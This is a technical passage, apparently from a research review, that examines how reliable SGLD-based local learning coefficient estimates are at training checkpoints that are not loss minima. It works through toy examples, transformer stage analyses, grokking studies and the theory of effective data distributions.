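Hoogland and colleagues report that strong enough localization gave them stable estimates throughout training. The strong-pull formula explains this stability, because a strong pull keeps the sampler where the loss is close to its quadratic approximation. But the stable estimate may be closer to a rescaled Hessian trace minus a gradient penalty than to a volume exponent. How close depends on how many directions have curvature above γ/nβ, which one would have to measure.

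For chains that fall to a lower region or diverge, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, gradually lowering the step size, and lengthening the chain until the loss trace is flat again. This advice is sensible when the chain starts at a minimum of the loss, but on a slope it produces a well-sampled negative estimate, because a weak pull toward the starting point and a long chain let the sampler achieve nearly all of the available decrease in loss.

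| Loss trace | Likely cause | Usual remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls from the start | w0 is on a slope | smaller nβ, stronger pull | hides real curvature and may not remove the error |
| settles, then drops | escape to lower loss | stronger pull, smaller steps or shorter chain | less exploration |
| still rising at the end | chain too short | more steps or larger ones | more computation, or less stability |
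| spikes or explodes | step size too large | smaller steps | longer chain |
| flat, but the estimate jumps when γ falls | pull too strong | weaker pull | greater risk of escape |

### Diagnostics

*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* tuned its sampler by sweeping nβ and ε and choosing values at an elbow in the results, then used loss traces to set the burn-in and chain length. Hoogland and colleagues plot the running estimate after each step for every chain, which makes explosions, slow convergence and escapes easy to see. They also check settings at several earlier checkpoints, because a sampler that works at the end of training can diverge at those.

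The random seed is reset before each checkpoint, so every estimate uses the same sequence of noise and, with a fixed batch size, the same batches. This removes random differences between checkpoints, which smooths the curve over training without changing its overall shape. Any error due to a nonzero gradient remains, because it is systematic.

Another common check is the MALA acceptance probability. Lau and colleagues recommend increasing the step size when this probability is too low and decreasing it when the probability is too high. This seems to be a mistake, since larger steps cause more numerical error and lower the acceptance probability.

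You also can't infer anything about the gradient at w0 from a good acceptance probability. On an exactly linear loss with no pull toward w0, every Langevin step passes the acceptance test with probability 1, whatever the step size, because the test detects steps that are too coarse for the curvature and a linear loss has no curvature.

One direct check is to compute the gradient on the whole dataset, which takes a single pass, and put its length into the formulas above. Another is to vary nβ under a strong pull. The strong-pull formula implies

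γ·λ̂/s ≈ ½·tr H − s·|g|²

If we plot the left side against s, we get a horizontal line at a stationary point and a line of slope −|g|² where the gradient g is not zero. The estimates are small when the pull is strong, so the plot needs more samples than usual.

### The benchmark of local samplers

Better samplers solve part of the problem. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared five samplers on deep linear networks with about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, using 100 randomly generated problems in each size class. The samplers were plain SGLD; RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, which adapt the step size to each parameter; and SGHMC and SGNHT, which add momentum. They ran every chain for 50,000 steps and used only the last 10%.

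Adam-SGLD had the same advantages over plain SGLD as RMSProp-SGLD. Estimates from both also varied less between runs than those from plain SGLD, although this difference was less clear in the smallest networks. Both methods ranked networks well at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values, so a user who only wants to compare networks can use a smaller step size.

Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSProp-SGLD because its failures are easy to see. Above a certain step size, the loss trace shows large spikes and the estimates exceed d/2, the theoretical maximum, by orders of magnitude. Adam-SGLD gets worse gradually, and its loss traces still look normal. In a small language model too, RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent estimates over a wider range of step sizes than SGLD.

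The benchmark used only exact minima, but there is little reason to expect adaptive steps to remove the effect of a gradient. For fixed step sizes, scaling each coordinate's drift and noise together changes how fast the sampler moves but not the density it converges to. The quadratic formula therefore still applies, and a more efficient sampler reaches the same negative value sooner.

### An estimator without a reference loss

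Much of the error comes from the reference, which is the loss at w0. In 2019, Imai proposed an estimator without a reference, which multiplies the variance of the sampled losses by (nβ)². Adding a constant to the loss does not change its variance, so the estimator does not need the loss at w0. When w0 is a minimum, the estimate converges to the same coefficient under the usual assumptions.

The variance estimator fails differently on a slope, because the loss varies there even without curvature. For an exactly linear loss, Cai shows that the standard estimator gives −s²·|g|²/γ and the variance estimator gives +s²·|g|²/γ. In the running example at (1, 0.5), with s = 21.7 and γ = 100, the quadratic approximation gives a variance estimate of about 2.5, of which only 0.05 comes from curvature. This is arguably worse than −3.6, because a reader can't tell from a positive estimate that something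 is wrong.

Minibatch noise inflates the variance too. Cai corrected for it by evaluating 512 batches at each sampled parameter and subtracting the variance that came from the batches, which was 78% of the total at epoch 40 of the MNIST runs. The corrected estimate fell from 1,385 at epoch 1 to 180 at epoch 40, then rose to 228 at epoch 100. The late rise appeared in all five networks. The size of the estimate depended heavily on the pull, and doubling the pull's width raised the epoch-40 value from 180 to 463.

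Cai also tested whether the late rise reflected curvature, by subtracting from each sampled loss the part that was linear in the displacement from the checkpoint. The variance of the remainder, or corrected variance, fell on average between epochs 40 and 100 and rose in only two of the five networks. The linear part and the remainder were strongly correlated, so the test cannot cleanly separate slope from curvature. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic tied to a stated width of the pull, not as an LLC.

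## Estimates at early and intermediate checkpoints

Lau and colleagues introduced their estimator in 2023 for parameters at a local minimum. Within months, *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* applied it to checkpoints throughout training, and others have since done the same for transformers, single attention heads and reinforcement learning agents. Later papers cite the earlier ones as evidence that the estimator works during training, so the early results matter beyond the small networks they studied.

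### Polygons in a small autoencoder

The toy model takes six inputs, compresses them to two numbers and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases, so the model has 18 parameters. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each data point has one nonzero input, chosen at random, with a value between 0 and 1. The columns of W are six vectors in a plane, and at the known critical points of L the longest ones form a regular polygon.

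The network uses all six inputs at the hexagon but only the first five at the pentagon, where the sixth bias is negative and the sixth output is always zero. In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth bias is 1/12, so the sixth output is always the average value of the sixth input.

All three are local minima of L, and each coefficient is half the number of directions in which the loss curves upward. At the hexagon and the variant, the loss curves upward in every direction except the one that rotates the whole figure, so the coefficient is 17/2. At the plain pentagon, the three parameters in the sixth column and its bias can also vary without changing the loss, so the coefficient is 14/2.

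| Critical point | Loss | Exact coefficient | Estimate (standard deviation across chains) |
|---|---|---|---|
| pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| pentagon with positive sixth bias | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

The estimates are roughly right, but each is too high. The middle one exceeds 9, the largest coefficient that a minimum of an 18-parameter model can have. These points are minima, so the comparison tests the estimator only where the LLC exists.

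Training also passes through higher-loss plateaus where the vectors form a square. For six inputs, nobody knows the exact coefficients there. The loss is not analytic at the squares, since its second derivatives depend on the direction of approach. With four inputs, the same paper finds coefficients of 4, 4.5, 5 and 5.5 for the standard square, depending on the region of approach.

### Discarded chains

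To get the estimates in the table, the researchers ran ten chains of 10,000 steps from each critical point, with 5,000 samples and γ = 0.1. They discarded any chain in which more than 5% of the sampled parameters had a lower loss than the starting point. They divided 18 critical points into six groups of similar loss and chose a step size for each group by hand, so that most of its chains would be kept.

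At a minimum with many curved directions, such as the hexagon, this rule is sensible because it removes only chains that have escaped to another solution. On a slope, however, it removes the chains that sampled correctly. In the running example at (1, 0.5), with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, about 97% of correctly sampled parameters have a lower loss than the starting point, so the rule would discard every long chain. It would keep only chains that had hardly moved or had moved uphill by chance. Their average estimate would be positive, while the correct value of the estimator is −3.2.

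The rule can also reject a correctly sampled chain at a true minimum if few directions are curved. With 5,000 samples, the best-fitting slope in the running example typically differs from the true one by 0.01. At β = 1/log n, about a quarter of correctly sampled parameters then have a lower training loss than (1, 1), and the rule would reject the chain. With 17 curved directions, this almost never happens. So the rule is most likely to wrongly reject chains at the most degenerate points, where a low estimate would be right.

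A chain that passes the filter has at least 95% of its samples at or above the starting loss, so its estimate is almost certain to be positive.

A separate problem is that the hand-picked step sizes may account for part of the ranking. They run from 5·10⁻⁷ for the highest-loss group to 5·10⁻⁵ for the group in the table. Over 10,000 steps, noise moves a weight in a flat direction by about 0.07 at the smallest step size and 0.7 at the largest. Chains that travel only a short distance tend to give low estimates, and the estimates rise with the step size across the six groups. The step sizes can't account for the whole ranking, because estimates also differ by 0.9 to 2.2 within groups.

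### Opposing staircases

For whole training runs, the researchers could not tune the sampler to each critical point because they didn't know in advance which ones a run would visit. They used full-batch SGLD with ε = 0.001, γ = 1 and 500 steps throughout. In one experiment, they started 400 SGD runs from samples of the Bayesian posterior and trained each for 5,000 epochs on 1,000 data points. The loss stayed on plateaus that matched the known critical points and dropped suddenly between them. The LLC estimate jumped upward at each drop, a pattern the paper calls opposing staircases.

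Singular learning theory gives a reason to expect this pattern, since the Bayesian posterior also moves from simpler to more accurate solutions as the amount of data grows. The paper proposes that the transitions in SGD training correspond to Bayesian transitions of this kind.

Some estimates at the highest-loss plateaus were negative. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* attributes this to sampling chains that dropped to a lower-loss solution, and argues that the estimates are still ordered correctly, with lower values at more degenerate points.

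The excess-loss identity suggests another reason for the ordering. With 1,000 samples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 145. The pentagon's loss is 0.0206 higher than the hexagon's, so a chain that starts at the pentagon and settles at the hexagon gives an estimate of about 8.5 − 3 = 5.5, where 8.5 is the hexagon's coefficient. A larger drop in loss gives a lower estimate. Chains that escape to lower-loss solutions would therefore make the estimates rise as the training loss falls, even if every solution had the same coefficient. The exact coefficients show that complexity does rise from the pentagon to the hexagon, but the staircase is weaker evidence that it rises over the earlier steps, where the negative estimates occur.

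### Stages in two transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) moved from toy models to two transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the later, retitled version of their paper. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was trained for 500,000 steps on in-context linear regression, in which each input sequence contains examples of a new linear function and the network must predict the next output.

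| Setting | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Chains | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, with the first 1,000 discarded |
| Step size ε | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Localization strength γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Batch size | 100 | 1,024 |

Two details affect replication. The stated rule nβ = m/log m matches the listed value for the language model, but for the regression model it gives about 148, not the listed 66.7. The printed SGLD update also contains γ/2 where the stated density requires γ. If the code follows the printed update, the actual pull is half as strong as the table indicates.

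Hoogland and colleagues then divided training into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. They smoothed the curve with a Gaussian process and computed its slope against the logarithm of training time. They placed a boundary at each checkpoint where this slope crosses zero, or where its absolute value reaches a local minimum below a chosen tolerance. They note that the result depends on the spacing of checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, the use of log time and the tolerance. Once these are set, the procedure needs no human judgement.

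| Stage | Last step | Change in test loss | Change in LLC estimate | What the network learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | common longer sequences, use of position |
| LM3 | 8,500 | −0.18 | −1.6 | attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 17,000 | −0.40 | +8.6 | induction: continuing a sequence seen earlier in the text |
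| LM5 | 50,000 | −0.34 | +1.8 | no significant change found |
| LR1 | 1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | the best prediction that ignores the examples |
| LR2 | 40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | in-context learning |
| LR3 | 126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | narrower skill, worse on unusually large inputs |
| LR4 | 320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | the same, as many normalisation weights fall to zero |
| LR5 | 500,000 | −0.03 | +3.6 | no significant change found |

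The boundaries between the language model's stages are hard to see in the loss curve, so their match with changes in behaviour is a real finding, although it comes from a single run. A comparison of five training runs with different initial weights and batch orders covered only the loss and LLC curves, which gave similar stages. LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five runs, but in three of them LM5 split into two stages. All five regression runs showed the same five stages, with very little variation.

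The smallest changes need more caution. When the researchers repeated the sampling with different random seeds in the regression model, the estimates had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training, which is larger than the rise of 3.6 in LR5. For the language model, they say that late estimates are too noisy to support conclusions about further stages.

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima and that theory for this case is missing. They say it is surprising that the procedure works at all far from a minimum, since one would expect the chains to drift towards lower loss. They conjecture that the estimate belongs to a different function, but they don't test this.

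Neither of the two cited precedents covers this case. Lau and colleagues tested deep linear networks at or very near a minimum. The toy-model study estimated learning coefficients throughout training, but it produced negative estimates with fixed settings, and its positive estimates at high-loss points depended on using smaller steps and discarding chains.

### How much of the curve the slope could explain

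A nonzero gradient tends to lower the estimate, so the estimate can rise as training levels off and the gradient shrinks, even if degeneracy doesn't change. This could produce some of the increases in the table.

For the language model, the pull is strong enough to use the strong-pull formula, in which the gradient lowers the estimate by (nβ)²·|g|²/γ, or about 4.7·|g|². The full gradient of the ResNet-101 that Zhang and colleagues measured had a length between 0.2 and 0.6. A similar gradient in the language model would lower the estimate by between 0.2 and 1.7. This is small compared with the rises of 26.4 and 22.5 in the first two stages, but as large as the changes in LM3 and LM5. The gradient may be much larger early in training, and a length of 2 would lower the estimate by 19.

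The regression sampler is more exposed. In directions with little curvature, the same formula gives 334·|g|², about seventy times as much.

The excess-loss identity puts a ceiling on the slope's contribution without using the gradient. The loss fell by 2.21 during LR2, and multiplying by 66.7 gives a ceiling of 147, almost exactly the rise in the estimate. The match is probably a coincidence. For the slope to explain the whole rise, chains at the start of LR2 would have had to lower the loss as much in 5,000 noisy steps as training did in 39,000, and their estimates would have been far below zero. Still, the ceiling is too high to rule out a substantial contribution from the slope.

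If no chain can reach a lower loss than the fully trained network, descent can't explain the falls in the estimate during LR3 and LR4. At the end of LR4, the loss had only 0.029 left to fall, so descent could lower the estimate by at most 66.7 × 0.029, or about 2. The estimate had fallen by 56 since the end of LR2. This fall is the best evidence in the paper that the estimator responds to the shape of the loss around an unfinished network. It fits the researchers' conjecture that the outputs become insensitive to many parameters as normalisation weights fall to zero.

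It is less clear whether the estimator responds to a volume exponent or to ordinary curvature. A direction contributes 1/4, half its maximum, when its curvature is γ/(nβ). This value is 0.2 for the regression model and 4.6 for the language model, so the language model's estimate leaves out most of the contribution from directions with curvature well below 4.6. Over the five stages, the language model's estimate rises by only 58, compared with 118 for the regression model, which has a sixtieth as many parameters. The settings differ too much for us to conclude that the regression model is more complex.

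### Single attention heads

An LLC estimate describes the whole network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) introduced two refinements. The weight-refined LLC lets only one component vary, such as an attention head, and holds the rest of the network fixed, so SGLD updates only that component's weights. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a chosen distribution, such as computer code, instead of the training distribution, so SGLD draws its batches from the chosen data.

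They applied both to the same kind of two-layer language model. The heads' curves looked alike at first but separated during training. When they grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm, the groups matched what the heads did. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, some performed induction, and the rest memorised common token combinations. In the second layer, heads with higher final estimates tended to memorise more combinations.

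Two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on the full training distribution, but one had a clearly higher estimate on code. When Wang and colleagues disabled each head in turn, the predictions that worsened most involved more punctuation and syntax for the head with the higher estimate on code than for the other.

The refined coefficients of the parts don't add up to the coefficient of the whole. In the running example at (1, 1), if we fix w2, the loss is (w1 − 1)² and the coefficient is 1/2. Fixing w1 instead also gives 1/2. But the coefficient of both weights together is 1/2 rather than 1, because a change in one can cancel a change in the other.

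The definition of the refined coefficient still requires the head's current weights to be a local minimum of the loss on the chosen data, with the other weights fixed. The volume formula uses the absolute difference in loss, so without this condition its exponent would be 1 for every head with a nonzero gradient.

Changing the data makes the condition harder to meet, because weights that are optimal for the full distribution generally aren't optimal for a part of it. Suppose the true slope in the running example is 1 overall but 1.2 on a subset of the data. At (1, 1), with nβ = 21.7 and γ = 100, the estimate is 0.23 on the full data, but the quadratic formula gives −0.4 on the subset. So even a perfectly trained network can have a nonzero loss gradient on the data of interest.

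Wang and colleagues list the assumption of a local minimum as a limitation and say that it is unlikely to hold during training. They don't claim that the absolute values of their estimates are accurate, but they have some confidence in the ordering, for example that a head with a higher estimate also has a higher true coefficient.

Where the gradient is nonzero, even the ordering of the estimates can be wrong. At the settings above, the strong-pull formula gives 0.01 for a head with a Hessian trace of 4 and a gradient of length 0.3, and 0.33 for a head with a trace of 3 and no gradient, although the first head has more curvature. The disabling experiments support the ordering on code in one case, but they test what a head does and don't measure its learning coefficient.

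### Grokking and reinforcement learning

In grokking, a network fits its training data early, but its performance on new data stays poor for a long time and then improves abruptly. Grokking is convenient for estimating the LLC because much of the interesting change happens when the training loss is already close to zero.

Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with squared activations on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the possible sums. They averaged their main experiment over 100 seeds and kept the sampler settings fixed at nβ = 30, γ = 5 and 600 draws from each of three chains. The estimated learning coefficient peaked and then declined, while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy climbed. They interpret this as a move from a complex memorising solution to a simpler general one.

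They limit this interpretation to the period after the training loss has collapsed, when they describe the network as close to local minimisers. Their use of squared-error loss supports this, because the loss can't go below zero and descent can therefore lower the estimate by at most nβ times the current training loss, which is 0.03 at a loss of 0.001. Few other intermediate checkpoints have such a tight bound.

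The guarantee covers only L_n. Before grokking, the network performs badly on new data and is far from a minimum of L. Cullen and colleagues state that they study the loss on a fixed dataset, so their early estimates concern the coefficient of L_n. They treat absolute values as meaningful only up to a scale set by the estimator. When they test their formula for the final coefficient, they check only that estimates grow linearly with the modulus and with the network's width.

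In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) asked whether the estimates could predict how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on the same task, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each of these 168 when it had only memorised its training data and again after it had generalised. Lakkapragada then used the two estimates and the losses to calculate the change in free energy, which should be linearly related to the logarithm of the waiting time.

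The fitted line sloped in the predicted direction, but the fit was weak. In a second test on 60 toy models of superposition, the line sloped the other way, and its direction depended on how the analysis identified transitions, so Lakkapragada called that test inconclusive. The paper doesn't discuss whether the checkpoints are minima. The omission matters because the free-energy formula multiplies any error in the estimated LLC by log n, which is about 7 here.

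In reinforcement learning, Elliott and colleagues replaced the loss with regret, the gap between an agent's expected reward and the best achievable one. They trained an agent to reach a goal in a grid. The goal was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the goal if it could, and finally it went straight to the goal wherever the goal was. Regret fell sharply at each transition while the estimated learning coefficient rose, as in the toy model.

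The prediction was derived from a Bayesian theory of agents before it was tested, which counts in its favour. The analysis also partly deals with non-minima, by treating the estimate as a true coefficient only near a local minimum of the fixed objective. But a chain on a slope also gives a higher estimate as regret falls, so the direction of the staircase is consistent with both explanations.

### Stable estimates and valid ones

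A curve of LLC estimates can be perfectly reproducible without measuring the LLC, as the two-weight network shows. In this example, gradient descent starts just off the saddle at (0, 0), in the direction of (1, 1), and the estimates along its path use nβ = 21.7, γ = 100 and perfect sampling.

| Point | Loss | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | −0.2 |
| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.92 | −2.7 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.56 | −5.1 |
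| (0.8, 0.8) | 0.13 | −1.5 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.23 |

Every run that leaves the saddle in this direction gives the same curve. The estimate falls until near the middle, then rises to a plateau. An automatic procedure would divide the curve into stages, but only the last point has an LLC, which is 1/2.

The curve is flat while the network lingers at the saddle and again once it reaches the minimum, so the flat stretches correspond to real events in training. The stage boundaries that Hoogland and colleagues found could be meaningful in the same way, even if the numbers between them aren't learning coefficients. There is less reason to trust their turning points, because the turning point in this example marks no change in what the network is learning.

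Reusing the same noise and batches at every checkpoint makes such a curve smoother but not more accurate. Agreement across training seeds is stronger evidence, since it shows that the curve reflects the task, the architecture and the sampler settings rather than a single run. But if each run has a similar gradient at a similar time, the gradient's effect on the estimates will also be similar across seeds. Hoogland and colleagues also found that estimates for the regression model hardly changed with the batch size, or with the size of the dataset beyond some threshold. A gradient's effect would pass these tests too, because the gradient doesn't disappear when measured on more data.

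Stable estimates can also be wrong at a minimum of the loss. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 500 points and got estimates below the theoretical value. The estimates were lower when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, which rules out the paper's explanation that restricting the inputs creates singularities by letting different coefficients give the same function.

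A more likely cause is that the pull reduces how much weakly curved directions contribute to the estimate. A cubic has four coefficients, so its learning coefficient is 2 on any interval. With nβ = 80, the default for 500 samples, and a pull of strength γ = 1, the quadratic formula gives 1.8 for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, and 1.2 for inputs spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. Better sampling would only bring the estimates closer to these values.

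Another of Lakkapragada's experiments used linear networks that multiply two matrices of size 100 × r and r × 100. Theory gives a coefficient of 100r − 0.5r² for these networks. The curve fitted to the estimates had the same shape but was roughly 13% too low throughout, at about 87r − 0.43r². This supports the common view that the estimator's rankings are more reliable than its values, at least for converged networks of one kind under one set of sampler settings.

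Ranking checkpoints is harder because the gradient changes along with the degeneracy. Hitchcock and Hoogland can score a sampler because they construct minima whose exact coefficients they know, either from Aoyagi's formula or from symmetries that map one minimum to another with the same coefficient. A checkpoint on a slope has no exact coefficient, so it can't be benchmarked this way. Changing γ and nβ and checking whether the order of the checkpoints stays the same would be more informative than repeating the ranking with another training seed.

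## Reading the estimate as the coefficient of simpler data

Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that an estimate made at a checkpoint that is not a minimum of L is an estimate of the learning coefficient of another function, which has a critical point there. Chen and Murfet suggest that this function could be the loss on a simplified version of the data that keeps the strong patterns and drops the weak ones. A network that has learned only the strong patterns might be at a minimum of this simpler loss without being at a minimum of L.

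Chen and Murfet prove that, under certain assumptions, the estimator returns nearly the same number for the full data as for the simplified data. They only suggest the other half of the proposal, that w0 is a local minimum for the simplified data.

### Splitting a distribution into modes

A language model reads a context x, which is a sequence of tokens, and gives a probability to each possible continuation y. We can write the true distribution q(y|x) as a table with one column per context and one row per continuation. Chen and Murfet treat such tables as vectors in a Hilbert space, a vector space whose inner product defines lengths and angles. For two tables f and g the inner product is

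⟨f, g⟩ = Σ_x q(x)·Σ_y f(y|x)·g(y|x)

so common contexts count for more than rare ones. Every conditional distribution is a point in this space. Most points are not distributions, because their entries can be negative and their columns need not add up to 1.

To find the patterns, we multiply each column by √q(x) and apply singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into a sum of simple pieces. After undoing the scaling, we get

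q(y|x) = Σ_α s_α·v_α(x)·u_α(y)

Each term of the sum is a mode, which combines a pattern over contexts, v_α, with a pattern over continuations, u_α. The singular value s_α measures the mode's strength.

Suppose the contexts "in" and "on" are equally common, and only "the" or "a" can follow them.

| | after "in" | after "on" |
|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| "a" | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The strong mode has 0.5 in every cell and a singular value of 0.71. The weak mode has 0.05 in the cells pairing "in" with "the" and "on" with "a", −0.05 in the other two cells, and a singular value of 0.07. If we drop the weak mode, "the" and "a" each have probability 0.5 regardless of the context.

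Chen and Murfet's simplest theoretical case is the absolute bigram, a context x that always leads to y, where y never follows anything else. It forms a mode by itself, with singular value √q(x). If a whole set of contexts always leads to y and no other context does, the set forms one mode with singular value √q(y). Chen and Murfet's formula for this case has an extra factor, the square root of the number of contexts. This must be a mistake, because the extra factor can make the singular value exceed 1, its maximum.

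They also decomposed token sequences from the Pile, a large collection of text and code. One mode links "to" with contexts such as "in order" and "in response", and another links a closing bracket with "(ii" and "(v". These patterns are recognisable, but the calculation left out the weighting by √q(x), so rare contexts counted as much as common ones. The mode for "to" has a singular value of 46, which about 2,100 different contexts would produce if each always led to "to", however rare they were. Ranking modes by these singular values therefore doesn't give the order in which the theory would drop them.

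Finding the correct order for real text is much harder. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, call it intractable to determine all the modes of a complex distribution. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, note that an exact calculation needs the full conditional distribution, which nobody knows. Both papers instead infer patterns from a trained network's responses. That is reasonable for interpreting a network, but a cutoff obtained this way would depend on the network. The modes also change with the lengths of the context and the continuation, and for longer sequences the data can be factorised in several ways, none of them canonical.

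### The effective data distribution

We choose a cutoff and keep the modes with the largest singular values. Chen and Murfet define the effective data distribution as the conditional distribution that the kept modes can form with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from q. This divergence is the extra loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true. The effective loss L_eff is the population loss when contexts keep their original frequencies and continuations follow the effective data distribution.

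In the table above, the kept mode can form only one distribution, the fair coin, so the effective distribution is easy to find. In general, an effective distribution may not exist. For example, if we drop the mode of an absolute bigram, every other mode is zero in that context's column, so no combination of them adds up to 1 there.

The same thing can happen without absolute bigrams. In a toy example from Gordon and colleagues, three equally common contexts end a sentence, and the next token is either a capitalised word or a newline. The first context is always followed by a capitalised word, the second always by a newline, and the third by a capitalised word with probability a. At a = 0.9, if only the stronger mode is kept, the column for the second context sums to 0.12, and no rescaling of that mode makes all three columns sum to 1.

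Chen and Murfet mention a cruder method, which sets negative entries to zero and rescales each column. It works in the toy example, giving 0.9 and 0.1 in every context, but for a dropped absolute bigram it divides zero by zero. The theorem's proof doesn't use the decomposition, and the theorem holds for any pair of conditional distributions that satisfy its conditions, so a different method of simplifying the data would work.

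### The insensitivity theorem

Take a region that contains every parameter the sampler visits, and suppose that four conditions hold throughout it:

- The gradients of L and L_eff differ by less than A. Chen and Murfet call this gradient-insensitivity.
- The losses L and L_eff differ by less than B, which they call log-probability-insensitivity.
- Moving a distance r changes the training loss by at most Q·r and its gradient by at most M·r. M is therefore a bound on the curvature.
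- The pull is strong enough that nβ·M < γ.

The steps must also be small enough, and the network must give every continuation at least some fixed positive probability. For a constant step size, the estimates for the full and simplified data then differ by less than

nβ·Q·A/(γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B

plus an arbitrarily small amount, with probability close to 1 if the dataset and minibatches are large enough. Chen and Murfet count the large minibatches as a weakness of their treatment, since SGLD normally uses small ones.

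The proof runs two SGLD chains from w0 with the same injected noise, one on each loss. At each step of size ε, the difference between the two gradients pushes the chains apart by at most (ε/2)·nβ·A. Curvature can multiply the existing distance by up to 1 + (ε/2)·nβ·M, while the pull toward w0 shrinks it by the fraction (ε/2)·γ. If γ > nβ·M, the distance never exceeds A/(γ/(nβ) − M). Multiplying this bound by Q limits the difference in loss caused by the distance, and multiplying again by nβ limits its contribution to the difference between the estimates. The term 2nβ·B covers the switch from one loss to the other, once at the sampled parameters and once at w0.

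According to the abstract, modes below some threshold don't affect the estimate, but the theorem gives no formula for that threshold. We have to choose a cutoff, compute A and B, and check whether the bound is small.

Chen and Murfet give informal reasons why A and B might be small. A network can't memorise every rare pattern, and before it has learned coarse distinctions it may have little gradient towards finer ones. For B, they assume that every dropped mode is an absolute bigram and that long contexts are exponentially rare. Using a vocabulary of 65,000 tokens and one bit of entropy per token, they conclude that contexts of more than about 33 tokens are long enough for B to be small. This is weak support, because most tokens in ordinary text follow many different contexts.

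They also check the conditions against settings used for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. With nβ = 10 and γ = 300, M must be below 30. They found no curvature measurements for large transformers, and the one figure they cite, for a ResNet with 270,000 parameters, is 150. From published gradient norms, they take Q to be below 10. If Q and M are both 10, then A = 0.1 and B = 0.025 give a bound of 1, but nobody has measured A or B.

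The limit on M varies widely between studies. Baker et al. and Gordon et al. sample from the same kind of density as the LLC estimator but use the samples to compute other quantities. Gordon et al. also adapt the step size in a way the theorem doesn't cover.

| Study | Network | nβ | γ | M must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues | regression transformer | 66.7 | 13.3 | 0.2 |
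| Hoogland and colleagues | two-layer language model | 21.7 | 100 | 4.6 |
| Baker and colleagues | two-layer language model | 30 | 300 | 10 |
| Chen and Murfet | Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| Gordon and colleagues | Pythia-14M | 3 | 300 | 100 |

The condition nβ·M < γ means that all curvature is below γ/(nβ), the level at which a direction contributes half of its full value in the quadratic formula. At a minimum where the loss is quadratic, the theorem therefore covers only settings where the estimator recovers less than half of the true coefficient. Two such estimates can agree only because the pull has made both small.

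This looks like a limitation of the proof rather than of the idea. The proof treats all curvature as driving the chains apart, but only negative curvature does. If the step size is small, a sharper argument would only need γ to exceed nβ times the size of the most negative curvature, however large the positive curvature is.

### Temperature as resolution

Because nβ multiplies both terms of the bound, raising it increases the bound even if the dropped modes stay the same. To keep the bound fixed, we have to lower A and B by moving the cutoff to include weaker modes. Chen and Murfet conclude that the inverse temperature β controls the resolution of the measurement, which shows only coarse patterns in the data at low β and also picks up finer ones as β increases.

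We can test this on the two-word table. We use a network with two weights in which the log-odds of "the" over "a" are w1·w2 after "in" and −w1·w2 after "on". At w0 = (0, 0) the network gives "the" and "a" equal probability, so it has learned the strong mode and not the weak one. For the full data, w0 is a saddle, since raising both weights lowers the loss. For the simplified data, w0 is a minimum with coefficient 1/2 and multiplicity 2, since the loss near w0 is about (w1·w2)²/8 above its minimum. This is the most favourable case for Chen and Murfet's account.

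The estimates below assume γ = 1 and perfect sampling, with population losses in place of training losses.

| nβ | Estimate for the full data | Estimate for the simplified data |
|---|---|---|
| 21.7 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | −4.5 | 0.36 |
| 72,400 | −362 | 0.41 |

The weak mode hardly affects the estimate at nβ = 21.7 but determines it at nβ = 72,400. Learning this mode would lower the loss by 0.005, which in this example is also the square of its singular value. A mode starts to noticeably affect the estimate when nβ times its squared singular value reaches about 1. This requires a singular value of about 0.2 at nβ = 21.7 and about 0.004 at nβ = 72,400.

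The table also shows a limit of the comparison with resolution. A higher β gives an estimate of −362 because w0 is not a minimum of the full loss, while the coefficient of the more detailed data is 1/2 at the nearby minima of that loss. Lowering β brings the two estimates together, but it also moves the estimate for the simplified data further below its true value of 1/2. A useful β has to be high enough for the learned modes to affect the estimate and low enough that the unlearned ones don't, and some checkpoints may have no such value.

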